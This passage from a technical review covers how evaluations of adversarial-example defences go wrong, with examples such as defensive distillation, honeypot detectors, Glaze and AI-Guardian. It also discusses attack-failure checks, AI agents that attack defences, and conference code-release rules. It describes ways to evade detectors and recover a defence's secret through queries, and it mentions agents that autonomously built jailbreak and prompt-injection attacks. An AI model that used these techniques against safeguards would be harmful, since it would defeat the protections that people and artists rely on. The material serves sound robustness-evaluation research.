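| 20% | 83% | 56% | 33% |

A designer who patches a defence repeatedly is more likely to get a false recovery. At the original rates, the chance is 19% with one patch. If the designer makes up to five patches and stops at the first that passes, the chance rises to 59%, assuming the attempts are independent.

A second evaluation helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same 20% error rate, it would raise the share of apparent recoveries that are real from 21% to 57%. Running the same faulty attack again would not raise that share.

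Nobody has measured these rates for patches, but the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke give a rough comparison. Carlini notes that the designers of ten of them had already tried an adaptive attack. If 21% of such defences were robust, a random sample of thirteen would have only about a 5% chance of containing no robust ones. But the thirteen were not a random sample, and most defences are not patches.

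### Extended defensive distillation

Defensive distillation made a network's scores so large that attacks could not get a usable gradient. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that attack success on CIFAR-10 fell below 5%. In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner published an attack that broke the defence.

In the same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the one-step attack FGSM. At ε = 0.3, FGSM succeeded 88% of the time against an ordinary network and less than 1.5% of the time against a distilled one. The paper did not discuss the new break. Its result added little, because FGSM depends on the gradient that distillation hides.

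*Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) examined the effect of the training temperature T. In the original evaluation, raising T from 1 to 5 had cut the success of the few-pixel attack from 91% to 24%, and T = 100 had cut it to 0.5%. Carlini saw the same pattern with that attack, but his own attack succeeded on every digit image, and the size of the change it needed had almost no relation to the temperature (a correlation of −0.05). A higher temperature had disabled the old attack without making the network harder to fool.

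In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel acknowledged the problem and redesigned the method. They kept the temperature T at 1. The first network processed each training image 20 times with some of its units randomly switched off, and the variation in its scores measured its uncertainty. The second network had an extra "outlier" class and learned to assign uncertain images partly to it. The most uncertain training image received a label of 90% outlier and 10% its true class, while an image with half that uncertainty received 45% and 55%. They also added a term to the training loss to counter the small changes made by an optimisation attack like the one that broke the original method.

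The patched defence kept little of the original except the use of one network to label images for another, so it was in effect a new defence with an old name. Its evaluation was better than the first. Papernot and McDaniel also made adversarial examples on other networks and found that these succeeded about as often as direct attacks, which is some evidence against gradient masking. But they tested only on MNIST, where accuracy on clean digits fell from 98.41% to 97.28%, and the optimisation attack still succeeded at some settings. They called the evaluation preliminary.

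Nobody appears to have published a re-evaluation of the extended version, but Carlini's thesis breaks two detectors built on related ideas, one with an extra class for adversarial images and one that measured uncertainty by switching units off at random. Those breaks are a reason to doubt the combination, though they don't show that it fails.

### The honeypot defence

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) defended a network by training it to choose a particular class when an image contained a small planted pattern, or trapdoor. An attacker who follows the gradient towards that class should find this shortcut first. A detector compares the network's internal activity on each image with the activity the trapdoor causes, and rejects the image if the two are too similar. With trapdoors for every class, the detector caught at least 94% of adversarial images from six standard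 attacks while rejecting 5% of clean ones.

After a leading security conference accepted the paper for November 2020, Carlini offered to test the defence, and Shan and colleagues gave him their code. *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020) records the whole two-and-a-half-hour session. He tracked the detector's AUC, the probability that it finds a random adversarial image more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC had fallen to 0.40 after 72 minutes, 0.25 after 116 and 0.017 after 142.

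In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) explains that his first attack added a loss for fooling the classifier to a loss for evading the detector. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula and failed, and he could not explain why their results differed. His improved attack alternated between the two goals. While the classifier was still right, he used each step to fool it without making the image easier to detect. Once the classifier was wrong, he used each step to evade the detector.

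Shan and colleagues described Carlini's attacks in the final version of their paper and tested two changes to their defence. The detector compared only a random 5% of the network's internal values, and each class could have several trapdoors. On MNIST, an attacker who knew exactly what the detector was looking for had succeeded nearly 90% of the time. Random sampling reduced the success rate to about 40%, while extra trapdoors made little difference. Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary and said both defences and attacks needed much more work. Carlini did not test the amended version.

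*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., June 2021) attacked the defence on CIFAR-10 with a similar method. At a budget of 0.01, the attack succeeded every time when the detector was set to reject 5% of clean images, whereas the originally reported success rate was 2%. It still succeeded 93% of the time when the detector rejected half of all clean images. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the adversarial images had evaded their detector.

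Bryniarski and colleagues describe the defence as including random sampling, but they do not report results with and without it or say whether any class had several trapdoors, so they may not have tested every variant of the patch. Sampling was unlikely to help for long anyway, because a random 5% of the values gives a noisy estimate of the same similarity. An attacker who pushes the overall similarity well below the threshold will usually evade detection, whichever values the detector picks.

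### Glaze

Some of the same researchers later built Glaze, a tool for artists. People can train an image generator on an artist's pictures to produce new ones in the same style. Glaze makes small changes to a picture before the artist publishes it, so that a generator trained on it learns a different style. According to *Glaze* (2023), artists had downloaded the tool more than 740,000 times by June 2023. Its designers warned from the start that future attacks might defeat it.

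The first published attack, IMPRESS, appeared in late 2023 and tried to remove the changes. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the attackers' code and found that the attack had little effect for artists other than well-known historical ones, whose work the generator had already seen. They also criticised how the attackers had measured success.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) designed the study in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* to meet such objections. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists and used human judges instead of automatic scores. The judges compared imitations based on protected pictures with imitations based on unprotected ones. If they preferred each kind 50% of the time, the protection had no effect.

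Glaze's designers had tested it against an attack that compressed a picture as a JPEG and then enlarged it with an AI upscaler. Hönig and colleagues replaced the compression with random noise, which the upscaler had been trained to remove. Against Glaze 1.1.1, this "noisy upscaling" had a median success rate of 40%. Even when the protection was left in place, judges preferred the imitation based on protected pictures 30% of the time. Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%, though it used a slightly different training program. Across the three tools Hönig and colleagues tested, noisy upscaling worked about as well for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%), so the main objection to IMPRESS did not apply. Most of the judges were not artists, because few artists were willing to take part.

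Glaze 2.0 came out after the user study, and Hönig and colleagues found that it did not stop their attack either. Glaze's designers then released version 2.1 with what its website calls "short term tweaks" against noisy upscaling. They agreed that the attack had largely worked against version 1, but argued that it often ruined faces and textured art. They had first tested with their own copy of the attack, and the original code produced better images when they obtained it. They still reported that 2.1 gave stronger protection than earlier versions, but supported this with sample images, not a new user study.

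In June 2025, a separate team reported significant weaknesses in Glaze and a related tool, NightShade, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025). By then the two tools had almost nine million downloads between them.

Even a perfect update would not protect pictures that are already online. An artist can treat them again and replace them, but a forger may have saved the old copies or may find them in an internet archive. Hönig and colleagues add that a forger who has some weakly protected pictures can imitate the artist's style much more easily.

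### Patches that held

Some repairs have done better, such as the fix for the average-pooling bug in the verification library auto_LiRPA and the corrected sensitivity in backpropagation clipping. In both cases the code had broken a clear mathematical rule, and people could check the repair without inventing a stronger attack.

Repairs to defences tested by attack have had more mixed results. TAR's second version made a narrower claim and kept a large advantage under it. Majority voting made DiffPure more robust within the usual budget, but a different kind of attack defeated it. The components added to Sabre and the honeypot defence to stop a known attack failed. These are few cases, and several come from the same team, so they only suggest a pattern.

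Famous failures also give a distorted picture of how often patches hold. A researcher who breaks a patch can publish the result, but one who tries and fails usually has nothing to publish. Suppose half of all patches hold, and researchers publish 60% of the failures but only 5% of the successes. Out of 100 patches, readers would hear of 30 failures and two or three successes, so more than 90% of the known cases would be failures.

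There is also a bias in the other direction, because many patches never get an independent test, which leaves only the designers' own figures. Extended distillation may be as weak as the original or may work well on MNIST, and we can't tell which from its absence from the list of broken defences.

### The case for patching

Ordinary software security improves largely through the repair of flaws found after release. Carlini acknowledged when writing about Sabre that most security defences get broken, though usually by novel attacks. His complaint about undocumented components does not apply when a fix adds a component that the paper described but the code omitted, because that fix restores the defence reviewers approved.

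Patching a defence is only partly like patching software. A software patch usually removes a particular mistake, and developers can keep the attack that exposed it as a permanent test. The patch may miss variants of that attack, but developers rarely claim to have ruled out every possible one. A robustness claim covers every image within the perturbation budget, so stopping one attack is only weak evidence that the defence will stop others.

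A patch's value also depends on whether it can reach everyone. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers can replace it for all users at once, and the honeypot's designers planned to reset the trapdoors if an attacker discovered them. But nobody can take back a picture that has been published or model weights that have been downloaded.

Glaze's designers compare it to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful without being future-proof. They argue that artists are being harmed every day, and that artists understand they will need to keep updating their protection. Hönig and colleagues answer that a weak tool can leave artists worse off, because some may publish work they would otherwise have kept private. They also note that the tool's changes make the pictures look worse.

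Which side is right depends on how artists and forgers behave, which neither group of researchers measured. If most artists would publish anyway and most forgers don't try to remove the protection, even a flawed tool prevents some copying. But noisy upscaling needs only free, ready-made software, and an artist who published because a patch falsely appeared to restore the protection cannot undo that publication when the next version comes out.

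## Tests that reveal a faulty evaluation

A reader can sometimes tell from the paper alone that an evaluation went wrong, because some robustness figures are mathematically impossible and others contradict each other. Most faults can be found only by running the code and watching how the attack behaves, and researchers have begun to use automatic tools and AI agents for parts of this work.

### The solid grey image

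The flat grey picture that cast doubt on the error-correcting-codes defence sets a limit for every classifier. At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any test image into the same solid grey picture, $g$, because no colour value is more than 0.5 from the middle of its range. The classifier gives $g$ one label, $c$, which is right only for the images of class $c$. If $n_c$ of the $n$ test images belong to that class, then

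$$R_{\text{true}}\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[f(g)=y_i]=\frac{n_c}{n}.$$

With ten equally common classes, the limit on accuracy for a plain grey picture is 10%. Random guessing does not raise it, because random guesses are also right 10% of the time on average. The most common digit in MNIST's test set makes up about 11% of it, so the limit there is about 11%.

Sabre's reported accuracy on MNIST at this budget was far above that. Carlini's blog post puts it at over 60%, while his short paper gives 92.66%, which GPT-4 estimated from a screenshot of a graph. It is unclear why the two figures differ, but either one proves that the evaluation was wrong.

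The argument weakens quickly at smaller budgets. Suppose two images of different classes differ by no more than 2ε at any pixel. The image halfway between them is within ε of both, so the classifier must get it wrong for at least one. At ε = 0.5 this applies to every pair of images. At 0.3 it applies only to pairs that differ by at most 0.6 at every pixel, and two handwritten digits nearly always have some pixel that is white in one and black in the other. The argument therefore sets no useful limit at 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST, let alone at 8/255.

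A defence that may reject images can also avoid the limit by rejecting grey ones. This stops working at a budget of 1.0, where the attacker can replace any image with a clean picture of something else, because a defence that rejected those pictures would have to reject ordinary inputs too.

### AI-Guardian

The graphs for AI-Guardian, a defence that S&P accepted a year before Sabre, showed attacks succeeding on no more than about 30% of images, even at budgets of 2.0 and above. With budgets that large, someone who knew nothing about the defence could have swapped each 7 for an ordinary picture of a 3 and succeeded almost every time.

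Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, lists further warning signs. The AI-Guardian paper claimed that an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of an image would succeed less than 15% of the time. This is implausible because MNIST digits lie almost entirely in the centre, although a model might still recognise the class from the border. The defence also depended on a secret, and its designers had not tested whether an attacker could work it out by sending queries.

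The secret consists of a set of pixels, a pattern to paint over them, and a reshuffling of the class labels. The designers trained the network to give the reshuffled labels whenever the pattern was present, and the server then reversed the reshuffling. They assumed that an attacker might have the network but would have to hack the server to get the secret.

Carlini recovered all three parts using the network and the defended model's scores. He first changed one pixel at a time to find the pixels that the pattern covered, since changing those had no effect on the scores. This takes 785 queries for a 28 by 28 pixel image. He then ran ten steps of PGD on the network to see which wrong class each class turned into most easily, which revealed the reshuffling. Finally, he adjusted a guessed pattern until the network gave the same scores as the defended model. He tested each stage on 100 models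 and recovered the secret exactly every time.

Once the secret was known, an ordinary attack at ε = 0.25 reduced the official models' accuracy from a claimed 98% to 0%. On 92% of images, the attack made the models predict the wrong class that Carlini had chosen. The paper's introduction gives the remaining robustness as 8%, probably because that figure counts every miss of the chosen class as a failed attack. AI-Guardian's designers acknowledged that the attack worked.

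### Results that contradict each other

True robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same as the attacker's budget ε grows, because every image allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one. If a graph shows attacks succeeding less often as the budget grows, the search for adversarial images must have failed at the larger budget.

AI-Guardian's graphs also showed attack success falling as the budget grew. On MNIST, APGD succeeded on 20% of images at a budget of 0.75 but on fewer than 10% at 1.0. Any adversarial image allowed at 0.75 is also allowed at 1.0, so the true success rate at 1.0 was at least 20%. A reader can correct any such graph by replacing each success rate with the highest one reported at that budget or a smaller one.

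A similar contradiction arises when a simple attack beats a thorough one. Carlini notes that in Sabre's results, 100 steps of PGD did less damage than one step of FGSM. This can happen without a bug, for instance if PGD's step size is poorly chosen, but the measured accuracy under PGD is still too high. Sabre's accuracy was also higher under attack than without one, which is an even plainer contradiction.

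These checks show that a number is wrong, but not what the right number is or what caused the error. They also depend on what a paper reports. If it reports only one attack at one budget, readers have nothing to compare. An attack can also miss half the adversarial examples at 8/255 yet still reach 100% success at a large budget, so a graph may look right even when the evaluation has a serious fault.

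### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues designed six automatic checks, each aimed at one way in which a gradient-based attack can fail.

| Indicator | What sets it off | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unavailable gradients | The gradient at the original image is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA, or take the gradient from the logits |
| 2. Unstable predictions | The loss varies widely among points very close to the image | Average the gradient (EOT) |
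| 3. Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that was not one | Return the best image |
| 4. Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving when the attack stopped | Take more steps or larger ones |
| 5. Transfer failure | The image fools the simplified model that the attack used, but not the full defence | Attack the full defence |
| 6. Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss |

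Two of the checks need a formula. For unstable predictions, let $L_0$ be the loss at the image and $L_1,\dots,L_{100}$ the losses at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001. The indicator fires if the average relative difference is at least 10%:

$$V=\min\left(1,\;\frac1{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|\right)\ge 0.1 .$$

For incomplete optimisation, let $\hat L^{(i)}$ be the best loss the attack has reached by step $i$. The indicator compares the progress made in the last ten of $n$ steps with the progress made overall:

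$$D=\frac{|\hat L^{(n)}-\hat L^{(n-10)}|}{\max_i\hat L^{(i)}-\min_i\hat L^{(i)}}\ge 0.01 .$$

If the best loss rose from 0.2 to 2.2 over 100 steps and was 2.1 after 90, then $D$ is 0.1/2.0, or 5%. The attack was still making progress, so the evaluator should run it longer.

Pintor and colleagues first check for missing and unstable gradients on ten images, because either problem would make a full attack pointless. They then run the attack on all the images, look for silent successes, unfinished searches and transfer failures, fix what they find, and run the attack again. If it still fails, they try the unconstrained attack on ten images.

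They tested this procedure on seven defences, most of which earlier work had broken. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 images under each attack. For APGD, which they ran with two losses, it gives the lower result.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD | Repaired attack | Indicators that fired on the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 28% | 9% | 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% | 2, 3, 4 |
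| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% | 1, 6 |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 4, 6 |
| Detector attacked without the sign function | 77% | 3% | 1% | 4, 6 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 3% | 4, 6 |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% | 1, 5 |

For k-winners-take-all, the repaired attack averaged the gradient over 2,000 random shifts of the image, kept the best image and took more steps. Indicators 4 and 6 still fired, which suggests that the resulting 9% robust accuracy was also too high. Tramèr and colleagues had reached 0.16% against one version of the defence, which supports that conclusion.

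APGD did nearly as well as the repaired attack on four of the seven defences, without anyone having to diagnose a fault. It did much worse on the two with unstable gradients and on JPEG compression, which it could attack only with adversarial images made against the undefended network.

One of these results can be recognised as wrong without an indicator. Pintor and colleagues attacked defensive distillation on handwritten digits at ε = 0.5, which is large enough to turn every image solid grey, so an accuracy of 95% is impossible.

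The indicators raised no flags on two sound evaluations, one of an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy and one of an adversarially trained network with 48%, but two is a small control group. The seven defences were also chosen because they had known faults, so the results provide little evidence of how often the indicators would catch an unfamiliar fault.

Some faults could go undetected by most of these tests. The gradient in Sabre's second release had the wrong sign but was neither zero nor especially noisy, so probably only the unconstrained attack would have exposed it. All six tests check for reasons why an attack failed, so none would detect attack code that exceeds its budget.

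### An alarm on respected models

Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six defences published in leading conferences and journals, five of them listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. Indicator 6 fired on all six. The unconstrained attack failed on two to five of the ten images for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth.

Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. The unconstrained attack's failure does show that something went wrong, because an adversarial example certainly exists when there is no limit on the change. But the search may have got stuck far from the original image, in a region that an attack limited to 8/255 never enters. Pintor and colleagues did not find a stronger attack that lowered the six models' accuracy, so their result is a reason to try other losses, not evidence that the published figures are badly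 wrong.

The indicator is also strict, because it fires after one failure in ten images. If an unconstrained search gets stuck on only 7% of images, the indicator will fire on about half of all models. The proportion of failures is more informative than whether the indicator fires, but ten images are too few to measure it well.

An attack that appears to be working properly does not show that a model is robust. Durgule recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 images for each of several small networks trained to recognise clothing. Two adversarially trained networks had quite different robust accuracies, but their loss rose along similar curves and their gradients were about equally steady from step to step. The number of steps before the first mistake did differ, but counting those steps is already close to measuring robust accuracy. Smooth curves are a sign that the attack is working, but robust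 accuracy still has to be measured from the attack's results.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

None of the checks on published numbers would have exposed Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, classifies them using several layers of one network, and combines the predictions with CrossMax, an operation that stops any single layer or class from dominating. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was high but plausible. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran an attack towards the class "cat" with no limit on the size of the perturbation, it produced cat-like features in the image, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

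Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed that two existing tests would have signalled a problem. One is to plot the loss on a small plane around an image, with one direction pointing towards an adversarial example. The plot was full of sharp spikes that would soon misdirect a gradient-based search. Switching off the randomness or averaging over many random runs made the surface much smoother, which suggested that EOT should be part of the repair.

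The other is a unit test that Zimmermann and colleagues proposed. The evaluator replaces the network's last layer and trains the new one so that every input has an adversarial example nearby. A good enough attack should then succeed every time. In this test, the original attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere succeeded only 60% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then built stronger attacks, mainly by replacing CrossMax with a plain average while searching for adversarial images, then restoring CrossMax to test them. The table shows the remaining accuracy on 100 images at ε = 8/255. Each row starting with a plus sign adds to the attack in the row above.

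| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + search without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a similar attack based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The unit test understated the problem. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 27 points, while the best attacks lowered it by 78, so AutoAttack found only about a third of the adversarial examples now known to exist. The planted examples were evidently easier to find than the real ones. An attack can therefore pass the test and still miss real adversarial examples, though any attack that fails it is too weak.

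The loss plot has similar limits. It shows only a plane in a space with thousands of dimensions, someone has to judge by eye whether the surface looks too rough, and drawing it requires an adversarial example to set one of the plane's directions.

Zhang and colleagues' own first report had the opposite kind of bug, one that exaggerated the attack's success. Their attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the permitted change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change grew to ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the mistake. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the attacked images to disk and wrote a separate script that only loaded them and tested them against the original defence. This kind of check catches attacks that wrongly appear to succeed, whatever the bug, but not attacks that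 wrongly appear to fail.

### Automatic warnings

Pintor and colleagues report that Croce and Hein added some checks to AutoAttack. The program prints a warning when it detects that a model's answers are random or that its gradients are zero. The warning should apply to Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which is randomised, but it does not change the accuracy that the program returns, and the user has to decide how to respond.

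RobustBench marks an evaluation as possibly flawed if AutoAttack's Square attack reduces accuracy more than its three gradient-based attacks do. Square changes random patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients. It should normally do worse than attacks that use them, so if it does better, the gradients are probably misleading. This is a good test for faults like the one in Sabre's first release, since Square never calls the faulty gradient code. But searching without gradients is slow and difficult, so Square can miss the problem too. If Square leaves 65% of images correctly classified and the gradient attacks leave 62%, the evaluation isn't flagged, even if the true figure is 11%.

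Gradient masking can occur without an obvious source such as rounding or randomness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2025) describes networks made by placing a small extra network in front of an ordinary classifier. After about one epoch of training at a low learning rate, they kept the classifier's accuracy and became unusually resistant to two of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. The paper attributes this resistance to gradient masking, even though every part of the networks was differentiable. A warning triggered only by random outputs and zero gradients could miss such a model.

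Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, presents a program that screens a model before running more than 50 kinds of attack. Its main test for gradient masking is the average length of the gradient,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\nabla_x L(f(x_i),y_i)\big\|_2 ,$$

and it counts a value *above* 0.1 as a sign of masking. A network whose gradients are all exactly zero, as in defensive distillation, would score 0 and pass. The program combines this test with two others, which look for a gap between attacks with and without gradients and for gradients that change when noise is added, and it reports masking if at least two of the three fire. A gradient that is zero everywhere hardly changes with noise, so a distilled network would probably pass the combined test too.

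Talluri tried the gradient test on ten models from RobustBench, and it flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy. One would expect this if the test measured weakness rather than masking, since small changes to an image usually affect less robust models more.

Talluri chose the threshold of 0.1 to reach a detection rate of at least 92% on 12 configurations known to mask gradients, so the reported 92% shows how well the threshold fits those cases, not how well it would work on others. The abstract also presents 92% as the share of alarms that were correct, which is different from the share of masked models detected.

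A second screening score ranks models without attacking them, by comparing the distance between classes inside the network with the spread within each class. Computing it took about 12 seconds per model, compared with 360 for AutoAttack, and the two methods largely agreed on the ranking of ten models. But all ten came from a leaderboard of robust models. An undefended network can also separate clean images well, so it could score well even if its robust accuracy is zero.

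### AI agents that attack defences

Carlini used GPT-4 to write all the attack code when he broke AI-Guardian in 2023. He supplied the ideas, including several that failed, and corrected some of the bugs. He thought he could have written the code faster himself. GPT-4 handled routine code well but made mistakes in more complicated algorithms. It never asked for clarification when an instruction was unclear.

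AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, tests whether agents can carry out an entire attack on a defence. An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions that stay within the usual limit on changes to each image. An attack succeeds if it more than halves the defence's accuracy. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 from a self-study course, for which published defences had been rewritten to make them easy to analyse.

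Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the real ones, although one passage in the paper puts the latter at 17%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the real code, with 21%, and worse on the course versions, with 54%. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the real defences, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that worked through four steps. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet

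- ran 31 correctly on an image
- obtained a usable gradient for 22
- carried out a successful one-step attack on 13
- extended it to a successful attack with many steps on 11.

Most of the failures came before any attack began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version did not contain. Other failures resembled those of human evaluators. In one case, a component had no derivative, so the agent made up a gradient for it, the sum of the input pixels, which did not help the attack. When an attack stalled because of a misleading gradient, the agent never found the right fix.

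The benchmark has limits. Some of the defences may be robust enough that no attack can halve their accuracy, so a perfect score may be impossible. The models' training data may have included published attacks on other defences, although showing an agent the relevant attack paper did not help it much. Carlini and colleagues also had to simplify some of the defences, and breaking a simplified version does not prove that the published one is broken.

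These scores are well out of date, but nobody appears to have published newer ones for AutoAdvExBench. Results on related tasks suggest that current agents would do much better. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of attacks on language models, the attacks' past results and a script that scored new ones. The agents worked without human help, mostly recombining known parts and tuning their settings, and produced attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods at jailbreaking and prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues needed much the same skills to break Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which took persistence with known techniques rather than a new idea.

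*ExploitGym* (2026) tested whether agents could turn flaws in ordinary software into working attacks. With standard protections switched off and two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. These tasks differ from attacking a classifier, but both require an agent to work through unfamiliar code, the step at which most AutoAdvExBench attempts failed.

An agent's failure to break a defence is stronger evidence of robustness when the agent breaks most weak defences. Suppose half of all new defences are weak. If an agent breaks 21% of the weak ones and fails on a particular defence, the chance that this defence is weak drops only from 50% to 44%. If the agent breaks 95% of the weak ones, the chance drops to 5%. Evaluators need to measure this success rate by testing the agent on defences whose weaknesses are known but whose attacks it has not seen.

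## Releasing code, correcting papers and re-running evaluations

Most of these tests require the defence's code and trained weights, whether a person or an AI agent runs them. Researchers found the faulty line in Sabre, the extra logarithm in the error-correcting-codes defence and the wrong sensitivity in backpropagation clipping because they could read the code. Whether anyone else can check a defence's figures therefore depends largely on what its designers release, and conferences differ widely in what they ask for.

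### What a checkable result needs

Without a defence's code, outsiders have to re-implement it from the paper. Carlini and colleagues note that the team who attacked the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times as long re-implementing them as evaluating them. With working code, they could have tested about six times as many defences in the same time. Re-implementing also introduces mistakes, such as the missing averaging in Carlini's version of stochastic activation pruning.

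Carlini and colleagues recommended in 2019 that researchers treat the source code as the definitive description of a defence, because a short conference paper rarely has room for every detail. This works badly when the code contains something the paper never mentions, like Sabre's rounding, because the reviewers then unknowingly approve a defence that differs from the one in the paper.

Releasing the trained weights matters as much as releasing the code, because retraining gives a slightly different network and some outsiders lack the computing power to do it. Croce and Hein could re-evaluate 49 models with AutoAttack because the weights were available. Brendel and Bethge had to train their own network, so they could not be certain that they had explained the published result.

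If the attack code is missing, an outsider can still show that a stronger attack works, but cannot rerun the original one to find out why it failed. The scoring code matters too, because success rates depend on how it counts successes.

Settings and seeds let an outsider repeat a run. Without the exact settings, it remains unclear which of two budgets DEEPSEC used for one of its attacks. Publishing the seed is not always enough, because a library may override it, as happened with TAR. Saving the order in which the program actually used the data is safer.

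Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release the same code and model they used in the paper, as far as the software allows, because a different model makes comparisons with the paper unreliable. They also ask for installation instructions that list every dependency, and a one-line script that runs the whole defence on a single input. Designers tend to write code that evaluates thousands of images quickly, but someone checking the defence needs to start with a simple version that is certain to be correct.

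Researchers could also save the attacked images, a step Carlini and colleagues do not list. A thousand CIFAR-10 images take up about 12 megabytes even at 32 bits per colour value, and anyone who has them can check an attack's reported success in minutes.

### Why a leaderboard's weights may not match the code

A leaderboard such as RobustBench solves part of the problem by collecting trained models in one place and attacking them all in the same way. But it tests the models' weights, and the code that trained them is usually hosted elsewhere. According to *RobustBench* (2020), the benchmark's own code has one licence, while the classifiers have whatever licence their designers choose.

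The submitted weights may not match the published code for several reasons. The designers may submit weights from a later or luckier training run, update their training code after submitting, or have to rewrite the image preparation step to fit the leaderboard's interface. In each case, the leaderboard's figure would be correct for the weights it tested, but someone who trained the model from the published code might get a different figure. Nobody appears to have documented such a mismatch on RobustBench. Designers could reduce the risk by publishing a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) for the weights behind the paper's figures.

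Researchers can also use a leaderboard as an excuse for not releasing anything yet. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024), which proposes a way to improve robustness, answers "NA" to a checklist question about access to its data and code. The checklist reserves that answer for papers without experiments that need code. The paper explains that the architecture and weights will go to RobustBench and will become public once RobustBench has certified the results. Even then, outsiders could check the robustness figure but would need the training code to check that the method produced it.

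### What the conferences require

Security conferences use the word "artifact" for everything behind a paper apart from its text, including code, data and trained models. USENIX Security, a leading conference in the field, introduced a policy of sharing artifacts by default with its 2025 edition, according to USENIX Security's *Artifact Evaluation*. For 2026, USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* set "immediate rejection" as the penalty for not sharing artifacts publicly and permanently, even if the conference had already accepted the paper. Authors could withhold material only if the reviewers agreed with their reason.

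A separate committee then compared the public artifacts with those the authors had submitted for review. Authors had to use an archive such as Zenodo. USENIX did not accept GitHub, where most researchers keep their code, because it does not guarantee permanent storage. Checks on whether the code worked and gave the published results remained optional.

The preliminary rules for 2027 are worded more gently, with USENIX saying it will "encourage all authors to release all artifacts" needed to evaluate a paper's main contributions. But every submission must still include an appendix that describes the artifacts or explains their absence, and acceptance still depends on publishing any submitted artifact that can be public. Authors have three days after the paper deadline to upload their files and may not change them afterwards.

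Such a freeze would have helped with Sabre's four code releases, but Sabre appeared at IEEE S&P, where artifact evaluation is still optional. For 2027, participation is "strongly encouraged" for accepted papers, and the conference offers three badges. "Available" means the artifact is in a permanent public archive. "Functional" means it is documented, complete and runs on other people's machines. "Reproduced" means the committee used it to obtain the paper's main results.

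The two machine-learning conferences ask for less. In 2026, NeurIPS encouraged authors to upload code and required them to complete a checklist, but told reviewers that a "no" on some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper. Under the guidelines printed with the checklist in *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity*, reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution. For 2027, ICLR encourages code and recommends a paragraph on reproducibility.

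| Conference | Must authors release code? | Who checks it? |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Yes, unless reviewers accept a reason not to | A committee checks availability; running the code is optional |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Yes, if they submitted it and it can be public; otherwise they must explain | A committee checks availability; running the code is optional |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | No | A committee, if the authors ask |
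| NeurIPS 2026 | No | Reviewers may look at it |
| ICLR 2027 | No | Reviewers may look at it |

NeurIPS also limits the uploaded file to 100 megabytes. A network with 25 million parameters, stored at 32 bits each, reaches that limit by itself, so researchers with larger models have to link to the weights or leave them out.

### A bug can be reproducible

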